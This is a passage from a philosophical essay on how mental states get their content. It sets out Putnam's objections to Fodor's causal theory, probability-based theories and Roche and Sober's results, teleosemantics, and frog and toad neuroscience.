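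Some other causes of the state don't depend on dogs. A well-placed electrode could set off the neurons however they were connected to animals, so the second condition is hardly ever satisfied. We can also ask why foxes should cause the state only because dogs do. We could say that the state means *dog* and Ann associates foxes with dogs, but this uses meaning to explain the dependence that was supposed to explain meaning. We could instead say, without mentioning meaning, that foxes look like dogs and her neurons respond to that look, but this makes the look the basic cause rather than dogs.

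### Putnam's counterexamples

In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam mostly tests Fodor's theory on words and suggests replies Fodor might make. His first example is pictures of cats, which cause people to say "cat" but are not what the word refers to. Fodor's theory requires that cats would still cause people to say "cat" if cat pictures didn't. Putnam thinks that if cat pictures didn't make anyone say "cat", the least far-fetched explanation would be that most people didn't know what cats look like. Cats wouldn't cause the word then either, so the dependence would run both ways.

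Putnam replies on Fodor's behalf that "cats cause 'cat'" means only that they *sometimes* do. Even if ordinary people didn't know what cats look like, a few biologists would, and cats would still sometimes make them say "cat". This threatens to make the claim trivial, since anything may sometimes cause any word. For example, Putnam's dog ate apples from his tree, so the sight of an apple was likely to make him mention dogs. Fodor can answer that the connection between apples and "dog" is not a law. Putnam has doubts about this notion of a law but accepts it for the sake of argument, and on that basis the objection about cat pictures fails.

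His next case is the invented word "superbillionaire", for someone with at least a hundred billion dollars. Suppose there are five or six such people, who hide how rich they are, and neither they nor their families or bankers ever use the word. Perhaps no superbillionaire ever causes anyone to say "superbillionaire", yet the word refers to them. Fodor could say that they would cause people to say it if people knew all the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on what the word means. Fodor could instead say that they would do so if people knew everything, but no human being could know everything.

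Putnam thinks Fodor's best reply is that his theory isn't meant to cover words with definitions. He objects that we can't tell which words have definitions until we have interpreted the whole language, and Fodor wanted to fix what each word refers to without doing this first. Putnam seems to confuse how we find out that a word has a definition with what gives it one. Perhaps a thought about superbillionaires is physically built out of other representations, as a sentence is built out of words. If so, it is composite whether or not anyone has interpreted it. Fodor did believe in an inner language of this sort. Putnam dismisses it because Fodor also held that all its concepts are innate, but the reply doesn't seem to need that claim.

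"Witch" is harder to define. A woman with magical powers may be a saint rather than a witch, and the definition can't require wickedness, because *The Wizard of Oz* has good witches. There are no witches, so none has ever caused anyone to use the word. Fodor could say that witches *would* cause its use if there were any. Putnam doubts that real magic is a coherent idea. Even if it is, he says, a truth about what magical beings would cause belongs to metaphysics, not to any natural science.

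These two cases may matter less than Putnam thinks. Causal theorists usually claim to give only a sufficient condition for a state to have a certain content, and they allow that some states get their content in another way. Ann's concept of a witch could depend on simpler concepts even if no neat definition links them. The theory would still have to work for those simpler concepts.

Putnam's last example is "soldier", an ordinary word with real things to refer to. Soldiers cause people to say "soldier", and so do people who pretend to be soldiers. For the pretenders' connection to the word to depend on the soldiers' and not the reverse, soldiers must still cause the word in a situation where pretenders don't. But as long as "soldier" means *soldier*, pretenders who tell people they are soldiers will get them to use the word. Putnam concludes that if pretenders didn't cause the word, it would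 almost certainly mean something else, and then soldiers wouldn't cause it either.

Fodor could ask us to imagine people who always recognise a pretender. Putnam answers that such people are very unlike us, and that to know who is a soldier they must already be able to refer to soldiers. A world with fewer successful pretenders, say one with better identity papers, would not be enough for Fodor if "cause" means "sometimes cause". He would then need a world in which pretenders don't cause the word at all, or at least not as a matter of law. The theory needed that reading of "cause" to deal with the cat pictures, so the reply to that case makes the soldier case harder.

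All these cases depend on which imagined situations we count as relevant, and Putnam thinks that choice depends on our interests. If I had put this lump of sugar in my coffee, it would have dissolved. Physics allows situations in which the sugar goes in and doesn't dissolve, but we ignore them as too abnormal. The law that sugar dissolves in hot coffee, other things being equal, doesn't guarantee that this lump would have dissolved, because it might be one of the exceptions. Putnam holds that the relevant situations are those it would be reasonable to regard as fitting what the speaker meant. If he is right, Fodor's "would" already depends on someone who means something. But Putnam doesn't show that a physical fact about Ann's brain, such as what would happen to these neurons if we cut that connection, depends on what any speaker means.

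### If "cause" means contributory cause

Putnam also asks what happens if Fodor replaces the everyday notion of a cause, which depends on our interests, with that of a contributory cause. Cats are then a contributory cause of people's saying "cat", but so is the past behaviour of English speakers, since nobody would use the word if earlier generations had spoken differently.

If cats didn't cause people to say "cat", the word would presumably mean something else. But it would still be an English word, and the past behaviour of English speakers would still be among the causes of people's saying it. If that past behaviour were not a cause, this would almost certainly be because English had no such word, and then cats wouldn't cause people to say it either. So the causal link from cats to the word depends on the link from past speakers to the word, but not the reverse. The dependence is asymmetric,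 as Fodor wanted, but it runs in the wrong direction, because it makes the past behaviour of English speakers the basic cause, and "cat" does not refer to that behaviour.

The argument doesn't depend on using a public word. Ann once learned to recognise dogs. Without that learning, dogs wouldn't cause her state, but the learning could still have contributed to the state if she had been taught to use that state for sheep. By Fodor's test, her belief would therefore be about her early education.

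Putnam thinks Fodor clearly meant the everyday notion of cause, and would defend it by pointing out that geologists use it too. Another possible defence is to keep contributory causes but count only those that are present when the belief is and absent when it isn't. This would include the dog but exclude Ann's early education. We can state this requirement precisely in terms of how much each cause raises the probability of the belief.

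### Ranking causes by probability

Several later theories compare probabilities without requiring certainty. Eliasmith (2005), who defends one such theory, objects in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* that the probabilities experimenters measure are never 1. By Dretske's standard, then, no measured neural response carries information about a stimulus.

Eliasmith also distinguishes two probabilities. An experimenter usually shows an animal a known stimulus, such as a bar at some angle, and records how a neuron responds. This gives the probability of the response given the stimulus. The animal has only the responses and has to work out what is in front of it, so the relevant probability for the animal is that of the stimulus given the response. Eliasmith thinks researchers have neglected this second probability, and his own theory uses both. On his view, a state's content is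 whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it.

Robert Rupert uses only the first of these probabilities. In *The best test theory of extension* (1999), he proposed a theory for concepts of natural kinds, such as dogs or gold. A term in the language of thought refers to the kind that sets it off most *efficiently*, meaning in the largest share of encounters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term occurs in four of a creature's six encounters with one kind, all three with a second, and one of four with a third. The term refers to the second kind, even though the first has set it off more often. Foxes are an easy case for this theory, because most of the foxes Ann meets don't make her think of dogs. But the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a child think of pigs more reliably than pigs do.

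Marius Usher uses both probabilities. According to *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever did cause it this time. Artiga and Sebastián write his two conditions for a state $R_i$ to represent $S_i$ as

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad \text{and} \quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j)$$

for every other thing $S_j$ and every other state $R_j$. The first condition says that nothing else makes the state as probable as dogs do. The second says that no other state makes a dog as probable. It is there because Ann may also have a state that responds to mammals in general. Dogs might be the best trigger for that state as well, if she seldom meets other mammals, but it is poorer evidence of a dog than her "dog" state is.

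These theories allow for error, since a fox can set off a state whose best trigger is dogs, but they have more trouble when error is common. Artiga and Sebastián's example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose that bees and droneflies each set off the predator's "bee" state 60% of the time. Then neither makes the state more probable than the other does, so on these theories the state represents neither. If bees evolved to look a little less like the typical bee, droneflies would become the best trigger. The state would then represent droneflies, which would leave it a mystery why the predator refuses to eat them.

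The predator may represent only bee-looking things, but people can think about bees, and they could still do so in a place where most of the things they took for bees were droneflies.

Usher's second condition also makes it hard for two states to have the same content. When you follow a moving object by sight and hearing at once, a visual state and an auditory state both seem to represent its path. But one will usually be slightly better evidence of the path than the other, and by the second condition the weaker one doesn't represent it.

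The theory still doesn't rule out nearer causes, such as activity in the retina, as what is represented. Neuroscientists usually say that the brain's fusiform face area represents faces. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that a group of neurons there fires strongly when a face is present, and that a face is the thing most likely to be present when they fire. Neurons in the thalamus are also active whenever there is a face in front of the person. The thalamus is nearer to the face area in the causal chain, so activity in the face area will normally depend even more closely on those neurons than on faces. The theory would therefore imply that the face area represents another part of the brain. The same reasoning applies to still nearer causes, until the face area represents only whatever directly triggers its neurons.

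Rupert's restriction to natural kinds doesn't help if types of neural state count as natural kinds. If they don't, the theory implies that nobody can represent such states, yet neuroscientists do so every day. Eliasmith adds a different condition, that a state cannot represent anything to which the brain's own computations connect it. This excludes the thalamus, though not the light outside the eye. It also excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that recent informational theories have no room for representations of representations. Many people also think that a computation is by definition something done to representations. If they are right, we need to know what represents what before we can apply Eliasmith's condition.

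### Why the nearer link wins

Artiga and Sebastián say that the nearer cause will *normally* win. A small example shows why. Suppose that Ann's retina is in a certain state with probability 0.9 if there is a dog, and 0.1 if there isn't. And suppose that she forms the belief with probability 0.9 if her retina is in that state, and 0.1 if it isn't, whether or not there is a dog. The dog affects the belief only through the retina, so

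$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{dog}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The first product covers cases where the dog produces the retinal state, and the second covers cases where it doesn't but Ann forms the belief anyway. The total is less than 0.9, so the retinal state makes the belief more probable than the dog does.

Changing the numbers would never put the dog ahead of the retinal state. The 0.82 is an average of 0.9 and 0.1, weighted by how often a dog produces the retinal state, and an average can't exceed the larger number. Even if dogs always produced the retinal state, they would only tie with it. By the same reasoning, the dog's parents rank below the dog, so this kind of theory at least stops the chain from running back forever.

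Averaging also explains why these theories are good at excluding foxes. Suppose that distant foxes cause the belief with probability 0.4, and that Ann meets them as often as dogs. The probability of the belief given *dog or fox at a distance* is then the average of 0.82 and 0.4, which is 0.61. The belief is therefore more probable given a dog than given the disjunction, and averaging is also why it is more probable given the retinal stimulation than given a dog.

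We could instead ask which cause is most probable given the belief. The answer then depends on how common dogs are. If a dog is present on half of all occasions, then given the belief, the dog is 82% probable and the retinal state 90% probable, so this test also selects the retinal state. If a dog is present on 95% of occasions, the dog is about 98.9% probable and the retinal state about 98.2% probable, so the test selects the dog. Dogs are then so common that one is probably there even when Ann's retina is not in the usual state. With these numbers, the test selects the dog only if dogs are present more than 90% of the time.

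This is an odd reason for a belief to be about dogs. Artiga and Sebastián object to letting content depend on how common things are, because we could then change what a frog's state means just by killing some bees. Ranking causes by probability also fails to exclude foxes from the belief's content. Whenever there is a dog, there is a dog or a fox, so *dog or fox* is always at least as probable as *dog*. If the belief ever occurs with a fox and no dog, then *dog or fox* is more probable, and the belief about the fox turns out to be true.

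### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober investigate whether any theory of this general kind can avoid both difficulties. They consider *purely probabilistic* causal theories, which determine a state's content using only the probabilities of the state and its possible causes. Their test is easy to pass, since a theory solves the disjunction problem if it selects *dog* over *fox* and *dog or fox* on even one possible set of probabilities where both animals sometimes occur with the belief. It solves the distality problem if, on even one possible set, it selects the dog over an earlier and a later link in the causal chain. In this chain, each cause raises the probability of its effects, and once we know the state of the retina, learning that a dog is present makes no further difference to the probability of the belief.

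Passing the test shows little, since the probabilities don't have to be realistic, but failing it means that no probabilities would give the right answer. The results were as follows, with X standing for a possible content.

| The state's content is X if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| T1: the state makes X certain | not solved | not solved |
| T2: X makes the state certain | solved | not solved |
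| T3 and T4: X and the state make each other more probable | solved | not solved |
| T5: X is more probable given the state than any rival is | not solved | solved |
| T6: the state is more probable given X than given any rival | solved | not solved |
| T7: the state raises X's probability more than any rival's | solved | not solved |
| T8: X raises the state's probability more than any rival does | solved | not solved |

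T3 and T4 are equivalent, because if X makes the state more probable, the state makes X more probable. T6 and T8 also seem to be equivalent under the measure Roche and Sober use, though they treat the two as different. T8 subtracts the state's overall probability from its probability given each candidate, which leaves the candidates in the same order. So Roche and Sober have slightly fewer distinct theories than they say, but this doesn't affect the result.

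None of the theories solves both problems. T5 solves the problem that the others don't, so combining it with one of them is a natural thing to try. Roche and Sober built 240 hybrids, half by joining two or more of the conditions with "and" and half by joining them with "or", and none of these solves both problems either.

Joining conditions with "and" can only remove candidates. T2, T6, T7 and T8 always reject the dog in a causal chain, so any "and" hybrid containing one of them does too. T1 and T5 always reject *dog* when foxes are also among the causes. Every "and" hybrid contains at least one of these six, so all of them reject *dog* in at least some cases. Joining conditions with "or" can only add candidates, so an "or" hybrid keeps any unwanted contents that its component conditions accept, such as the retinal state from T6 or *dog or fox* from T5.

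Roche and Sober consider three responses, none of which helps. The first is to weaken the theories, so that each gives only a necessary condition for a content, or only a sufficient one. The second is to use the statistician's measure of correlation. The third is to use the standard measure of mutual information, which is how much knowing about one thing tells us on average about another. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the belief shares at least as much information with the retinal state as with the dog, because the dog affects the belief only through the retina.

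The response they find promising is to measure differently how much the state supports each candidate. T7 subtracts X's ordinary probability from its probability given the state. Their new theory, T11, squares both numbers first:

$$P(X \mid \text{state})^2 - P(X)^2$$

The content is the candidate with the highest score. Surprisingly, this theory passes both tests. On one set of probabilities that Roche and Sober give for a causal chain, the middle link, which corresponds to the dog, scores 0.393, the nearer link 0.377 and the further one 0.277.

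They don't believe T11 is the right theory. They call the measure strange-looking and ask why we should square the probabilities rather than cube them. The theory also fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem, in which dogs and foxes both make the belief more probable, as they surely do for Ann. The probability of *dog or fox* is the sum of the two separate probabilities, and squaring a sum gives more than adding the squares, so the disjunction gets the highest score. T11 doesn't solve the distality problem in every case either. With the values 0.9 and 0.1 from the earlier example, it selects the retina however common dogs are.

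Still, Roche and Sober think the search should go on. They compare it to the attempt to explain organisms' traits by natural selection, which nobody should abandon just because some traits remain unexplained. But T11 mainly shows that their negative result doesn't cover every purely probabilistic theory. It gives us little reason to expect that one of the remaining theories is true. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, offers another information-based theory, which he says solves the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction, but a theory could solve both and still place the endpoint at the retina.

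T6 selects the last link before the belief as the endpoint, without relying on anyone's interests. This counts against Feser's claim that nothing in the physical world marks out one link in the chain. The difficulty for T6 is that hardly anyone thinks our beliefs are about that last link.

Even if a theory picked out the dog, it wouldn't explain why the thought in Feser's example represents the cat and the piece of broken glass does not. Artiga and Sebastián point out that everything with causes carries information about them, so the glass carries information about the cat too. We may be able to use probabilities to work out what a state represents once we know that it represents something, but not to work out which states represent anything. Neuroscientists often look for something more. Pohl and colleagues (2026) sort the field's evidence for representation into four kinds: whether a neural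 response is sensitive to a feature, whether it is specific to that feature, whether it stays the same when other features change, and whether the brain uses it further downstream. The glass lacks the fourth kind of evidence, because nothing uses it in this way.

Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a theory of content should appeal to functions. A state might have the function of representing a dog even though it depends more closely on the retina. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues by contrast that statistical relations can account for misrepresentation without functions. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the state represents the dog rather than the retina. If explaining that requires a function, Artiga and Sebastián are right to wonder how much information still contributes to the explanation of content.

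## Fixing the endpoint by biological function

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function of that state, or of the mechanism that makes or uses it. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, its inner state has many causes. Supporters of teleosemantics think that facts about what helps the frog survive can settle which of these causes the state is about. The frog's need for food doesn't depend on our interests. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau proposed the best-known versions in 1984. Putnam, Fodor and Daniel Dennett have argued that biological functions are not definite enough to settle what a state is about.

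### What a trait is for

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Most teleosemanticists explain the difference by history. A trait's *etiological function* is, roughly, what earlier traits of its type did that caused selection to preserve them. Selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, not because they made a noise. On Karen Neander's more exact 1991 definition for physiology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an organ's function is to do what organs of its type did to help the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, provided that this is why natural selection favoured the genes for the organ.

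A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what its predecessors did and not on what it can do now. Causal theorists need something like this to explain error. If a heart can fail to do what it is for, perhaps a mental state can be for indicating dogs and still occur when there is only a fox.

A trait can be there because of something it does, even when doing that isn't its function. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a counterexample to Larry Wright's definition of function. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets electricity run through him, and he keeps gripping because it does, but conducting electricity is hardly what the grip is for. Wright later required that the effect be a "virtue". Millikan and Neander instead require a process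 of selection.

A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designers intended it to. A theory of unborrowed content can't use functions like that, since intentions already have content. It also seems unable to use a rival account from the philosophy of biology, on which a part's function is its contribution to whatever activity of the system we are analysing. Somebody has to choose the activity, and Feser would ask whose interests guided the choice. The etiological account avoids this problem because whether selection favoured hearts for pumping is a matter of historical fact.

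Natural selection probably gave Ann no special state for dogs. But most teleosemanticists also allow functions that come from learning, where a creature keeps a response because it was useful. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) adds that a new item can derive a function from the function of the device that produced it. So a concept Ann acquired last week could have a function, even though none of her ancestors had it.

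### What the consumer needs

Millikan compares representations to messages. A *producer* makes the message and a *consumer* uses it to do its job, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. To find out what the splash means, Millikan asks when diving helped earlier beavers survive. It helped when danger was present, and otherwise it wasted energy. So the splash means that there is danger here and now.

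The time and place of the splash are part of the message, since a splash at another pond means danger at that pond. A honeybee's dance follows a more complicated rule, in which the direction and length of one part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. For Millikan, content always comes from a rule of this kind, and the right rule is the one that had to hold for the consumers to do their job.

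In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that shoot out the tongue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory, we find the content of the state between them in two steps:

1. Identify what the consumer has the function of doing. The tongue mechanisms have the function of getting food into the frog.
2. Look at the past occasions on which they did this and thereby helped frogs to survive and reproduce, and ask what the state had to correspond to for this to happen in the usual way. It had to correspond to food, at that place and at that moment.

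The state therefore means that frog food is there. If a frog snaps at a piece of cardboard, its state is false, because there is no food there and the consumer's success has depended on there being food.

"The usual way" need not be the most frequent one. Most splashes could be false alarms, so long as diving saved enough beavers when the danger was real. This gives Millikan an advantage over theories that compare probabilities, which have trouble with a predator that avoids harmless droneflies because they look like bees. Even if droneflies set off the predator's state more reliably than bees do, the state can still mean *bee*, because avoiding bees saved the predator's ancestors from being stung.

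On this account, the endpoint depends on the consumer's history and not on who is describing the frog. Light from the fly does not feed the frog, and neither do the fly's parents, since how the fly came to exist makes no difference to the frog once the fly is in its mouth. Oxygen and gravity are harder to exclude because no frog would ever have caught anything without them. They resemble Putnam's vessel without holes. Nicholas Shea and Karl Bergman propose counting only conditions specific to the state, which are those that are not required, and do not normally hold, when the state is absent. This would exclude oxygen but keep food.

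As a child, Ann might have learned to call and hold out her hand when she was in a certain state, and this tended to turn out well when the animal was a dog. Her state would then mean *dog*, and it would be false on the evening of the fox. This is only a sketch, because adults use a belief about dogs for many purposes, and it is not obvious which should count as the consumer's job.

In Papineau's version, content also depends on what a representation leads to. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau borrows an example from research on vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean *leopard*, *eagle* and *snake* because each response would help a monkey survive when that predator is present.

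For creatures with beliefs and desires, Papineau starts with desires. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and the content of a belief is the condition under which acting on the belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desires it works with. If a belief and my desire for food together make me go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Papineau explains the content of desires by their history, so he doesn't take for granted the kind of interest that Putnam and Feser warn against.

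The details of this account are harder to work out. My trip to the fridge also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether I can walk. Even if all of these are true, I could fail for lack of oxygen, which I may have no beliefs about. Some desires are also too new to have benefited anyone's ancestors, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could answer that such desires are built from concepts that got their content in simpler desires, but he would have to explain how.

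### What frogs and toads respond to

Philosophers took the example of the frog from an experiment by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959). *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* starts from the observation that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any small object that moves like an insect. The researchers wanted to know what the eye sends to the brain. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the retina with small spots of light, which would not reveal a fibre's response to whole shapes.

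The experimenters opened a small flap of bone in the frog's head and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve or from their endings in the brain. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and they moved objects over its inner surface by sliding a magnet along the outside. They found four main types of fibre. One type, named "net convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects. A fibre of this type responded well to a dark square slightly wider than the area it covered if the square entered corner first, but not at all if it entered edge first. Changes in the general lighting made little difference.

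In another test, Lettvin and his colleagues waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre again did not respond. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

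So the same experiment led them to describe one type of fibre in two ways. Their stated rule was to name a fibre after the quality that excites it most, which favours a name that refers to convexity or to small dark moving things. The word "bug" reflects what they knew about a frog's diet. Their frogs lay still on a cork platform throughout, so the recordings also don't show what, if anything, these fibres made a frog do.

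The connection with behaviour is clearer in toads. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises decades of research by Ewert's group. The group moved black shapes around a toad at constant speed, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards them. Toads treated a stripe as prey if it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but not if it moved upright. The laboratory called the upright stripe an "antiworm". Toads have this preference after they change from tadpoles, without any experience of catching prey, so it seems to be a product of evolution rather than of individual learning.

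Ewert and his colleagues also recorded from neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, while toads moved freely. When a wormlike stripe appeared, a neuron of one type fired rapidly just before the toad turned towards the stripe. Another neuron of this type, which covered the area straight ahead, fired rapidly just before the toad snapped, and it stopped firing during the snap. An antiworm produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed motionless. If the toad wasn't ready to hunt, even the wormlike stripe had only a weak effect.

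Two interventions suggest that these neurons help cause the behaviour. When the researchers destroyed a nearby area that normally inhibits the neurons, both the neurons and the toad stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms. When they passed a current through the layer that contains the neurons, the toad tried to catch prey that wasn't there. This is much like the electrode that might produce Ann's belief in a dog, and Millikan would count it as a misrepresentation.

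Ewert thinks "worm detectors" is the wrong name because the neurons respond "preferably but not exclusively" to wormlike objects. He prefers "prey detectors", because the stimulus covers a whole category that includes beetles, woodlice and millipedes. But he defines that category by what toads try to catch, and in the laboratory they try to catch black stripes. So we can't tell from the name whether the neurons represent food. The experiments show what activates the neurons and what they help to cause. Philosophers can accept these findings and still disagree about whether a toad makes a mistake when it turns towards a moving stripe.

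### The dog and the synthetic steak

Putnam thinks there may be nothing to disagree about. The Gifford Archives' *Does Evolution Explain Representation?*, the chapter of *Renewing Philosophy* before his discussion of Fodor, uses a dog rather than a frog. Putnam supposes that selection gave dogs an inner state that responds to the sight of meat and makes them try to eat it, and he asks whether that state means *meat*.

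Putnam imagines a steak made of vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes exactly like meat. A dog eats it and is happy. We could say that the dog falsely believed the steak was meat, or that its idea of meat included such steaks all along. Putnam says it makes no sense to ask which is right. A person who learned what the steak was made of would take back the judgement that it was meat, but a dog can't, because it has no thoughts about whether its food came from an animal. Nothing else about the dog settles the question.

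He thinks appealing to evolution doesn't help, since we could just as well say that selection favoured the state because it signals something edible with a certain look, smell and taste. One might reply that synthetic steak played no part in the evolution of dogs. But neither did canned meat, and the teleosemanticist presumably wants to say that a dog is right about canned meat. Poisoned meat played no part either, since the dogs that ate it did not survive to breed, so by the same reasoning we could say that the state means *unpoisoned meat*.

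Putnam also compares dogs with gazelles. Fast gazelles escaped lions and had more offspring, but nobody thinks this gives a gazelle an idea of running fast. He concludes that "evolution won't give you more intentionality than you pack into it", and that any reference we find in the story comes from our description of it. Feser (2011) agrees and adds that the theorist must presuppose that the dog's neural structures represent things in a way that the gazelle's legs do not.

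The gazelle comparison seems the weakest part of the argument. Neither a leg nor the piece of broken glass in Feser's example is a message that one mechanism makes for another to use, so Millikan's theory implies that neither represents anything. Some critics, including Tyler Burge, think teleosemantic theories still count too many things as representations, but that is a different complaint from Feser's.

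Putnam has a further reason for denying that a dog's states are true or false. People can ask whether a belief was true as well as whether it was successful, and dogs can't, so he thinks the difference between truth and success doesn't exist for a dog. But a difference can exist even if the animal can't notice it. Suppose a frog snaps at a drifting seed and happens to catch a gnat that flies past a moment later. The frog gets its meal, but not in the usual way, and on Millikan's theory its state was false.

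Putnam's claim about rival descriptions is more serious, but he reaches it too quickly. By his own account, to say that selection favoured speed in gazelles is partly to say that they would have survived less often if they had been slower. We can apply the same test to the dog. If food had looked different, the dog's state would not have occurred. If things that looked like meat had not been nourishing, eating them would not have helped. So the look and the nourishment played different parts in the selection of the state, however we describe it. We still don't know whether the look or the nourishment determines the state's content.

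### Food, a fly, or something small and dark

Fodor makes a similar argument about the frog. He assumes, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. Snapping at flies is then just as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can equally well say that the frog's detector has the function of detecting either. If the content depends on which description we choose, it is not a fact of nature.

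In real life, the properties don't always occur together. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, mention that toads may approach leaves moving in the wind and objects floating on water, and suggest that toads stop responding to repeated stimuli partly to avoid wasting effort on them. But showing that the properties can occur separately doesn't fully answer Fodor. The frog's detector responded to small dark things, which led the frog to catch them, get nutrients, survive and breed. Selection favoured the whole sequence, and we could call each step the detector's function.

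The main proposals for the frog's state give different verdicts about mistakes. Suppose the state occurs on three occasions:

| Proposed content | A drifting leaf, small and dark | An edible beetle, small and dark | An edible moth, large and pale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Millikan) | mistaken | correct | correct |
| Small dark moving thing (Neander) | correct | correct | mistaken |
| Small dark moving food (Nicholas Agar) | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
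| Fly (Manolo Martínez) | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Millikan chooses food because food is what the consumer needed. Paul Pietroski objects with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red and that they enjoy being in. It leads them up a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the state only because it helps them avoid snorf. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state therefore means that there are no snorf here, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

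The kimu example shows how far her theory is from the crude causal theory. What matters for the state's content is that the state coincided with the absence of snorf on the occasions when it helped, even though their absence does not cause it. She does not look for the content by following the causal chain back from the state, so a chain with no natural ends is no problem for her. But she may have moved too far from the causal theory, because her theory can assign a content to which the creature is quite insensitive.

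Millikan's theory also seems to make contents too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, nor would a fly with a crow beside it, so the frog's state might mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Putnam's poisoned meat raises the same problem. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing a state with that content only if it were sensitive to signals that carried such information, and there are none. This is plausible for the crow but less so for infection. If most flies are healthy, a fly's appearance is evidence of healthy food as well as of food, and she has to explain why only *food* is in the content.

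Neander makes sensitivity the main condition. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red. She argues that error is still possible on this view. Frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, and on her theory these frogs misrepresent what they see.

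But on Neander's theory, healthy frogs and toads make no mistake when they respond to cardboard, which many people will find odd. The result is more troubling in Ann's case. If her eyes can respond only to the look of a dog, she makes no mistake when she responds to a fox that has the same look in poor light. Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states, so she can say that Ann's belief gets its content in some other way, but she then still needs an account of beliefs.

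Other philosophers accept that the frog's state has no single correct content. Dennett thinks content is always relative to a stance we take towards a system. Putnam notes that Dennett made the point about descriptions while praising Millikan, who thinks content does not depend on our stance. Bergman defends a milder view. He thinks the indeterminacy is like vagueness, and that there are good reasons to expect it not to spread to human beliefs. Such indeterminacy would explain why philosophers have failed to agree about the frog. Whether he is right about people matters a great deal, because Ann was wrong about the fox only if she was thinking *dog* rather than *thing that looks like a dog*.

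This kind of indeterminacy helps Feser only a little, however. The fly is both the food and the small dark moving thing, so the proposals in the table disagree about how the frog's state classifies an object, not about which link of the causal chain the object is. In Garson's terms, this is the vertical problem, not the horizontal one. Even if it remains unsolved, there could still be a fact, independent of anyone's interests, that the state is about something in front of the frog and not about the fly's parents.

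### Is a need an interest?

A frog can need food without thinking about it, and natural selection could favour its ancestors' tongues without those ancestors thinking about anything. So step 5 of the argument against causal theories, the claim that interests presuppose content, does not apply to the frog's needs or to the houseplant's.

An etiological theory requires only that frogs with a certain mechanism left more descendants because of what it did. It doesn't require that survival be good. Parasites' organs have functions too, whether or not we value parasites. Someone might still object that "need" is a disguised value judgement, because to say that a frog needs food is to say that things go badly for it without food, and perhaps nothing is bad unless somebody cares about it. The word is slightly misleading here, since the theory doesn't rely on that judgement. Talk of what Mother Nature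 wants is misleading in the same way, and the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as probably a metaphor when Millikan speaks of biological purposes.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer when it concerns explanation. On Millikan's theory, we find the content by asking which condition helps to explain the consumer's past success. Putnam's pressure cooker example was meant to show that what counts as the explanation depends on what we want to know. In a note to his chapter, Putnam complains that Millikan takes the notion of a legitimate explanation as basic, although it already involves content. She could perhaps do without the word "explanation". Food was present when snapping fed the frog and absent when it didn't, while oxygen was present in both cases, and this is true whether or not anyone wants an explanation. Her theory would still rely on claims about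 causes and about what would have happened otherwise, as every causal theory does.

Putnam's favourite argument is that the theory does not need evolution. He thinks it relies instead on claims about what would have happened, such as that I would not normally say I see a cat unless I were seeing one, and any philosopher can use such claims without mentioning ancestors. However, that example depends on the word "normally". Fodor had asked what reason a theorist could have, other than preference, for counting noon but not dusk as normal. A history of selection provides one, because the normal conditions are those in which the mechanism had the effects it was selected for.

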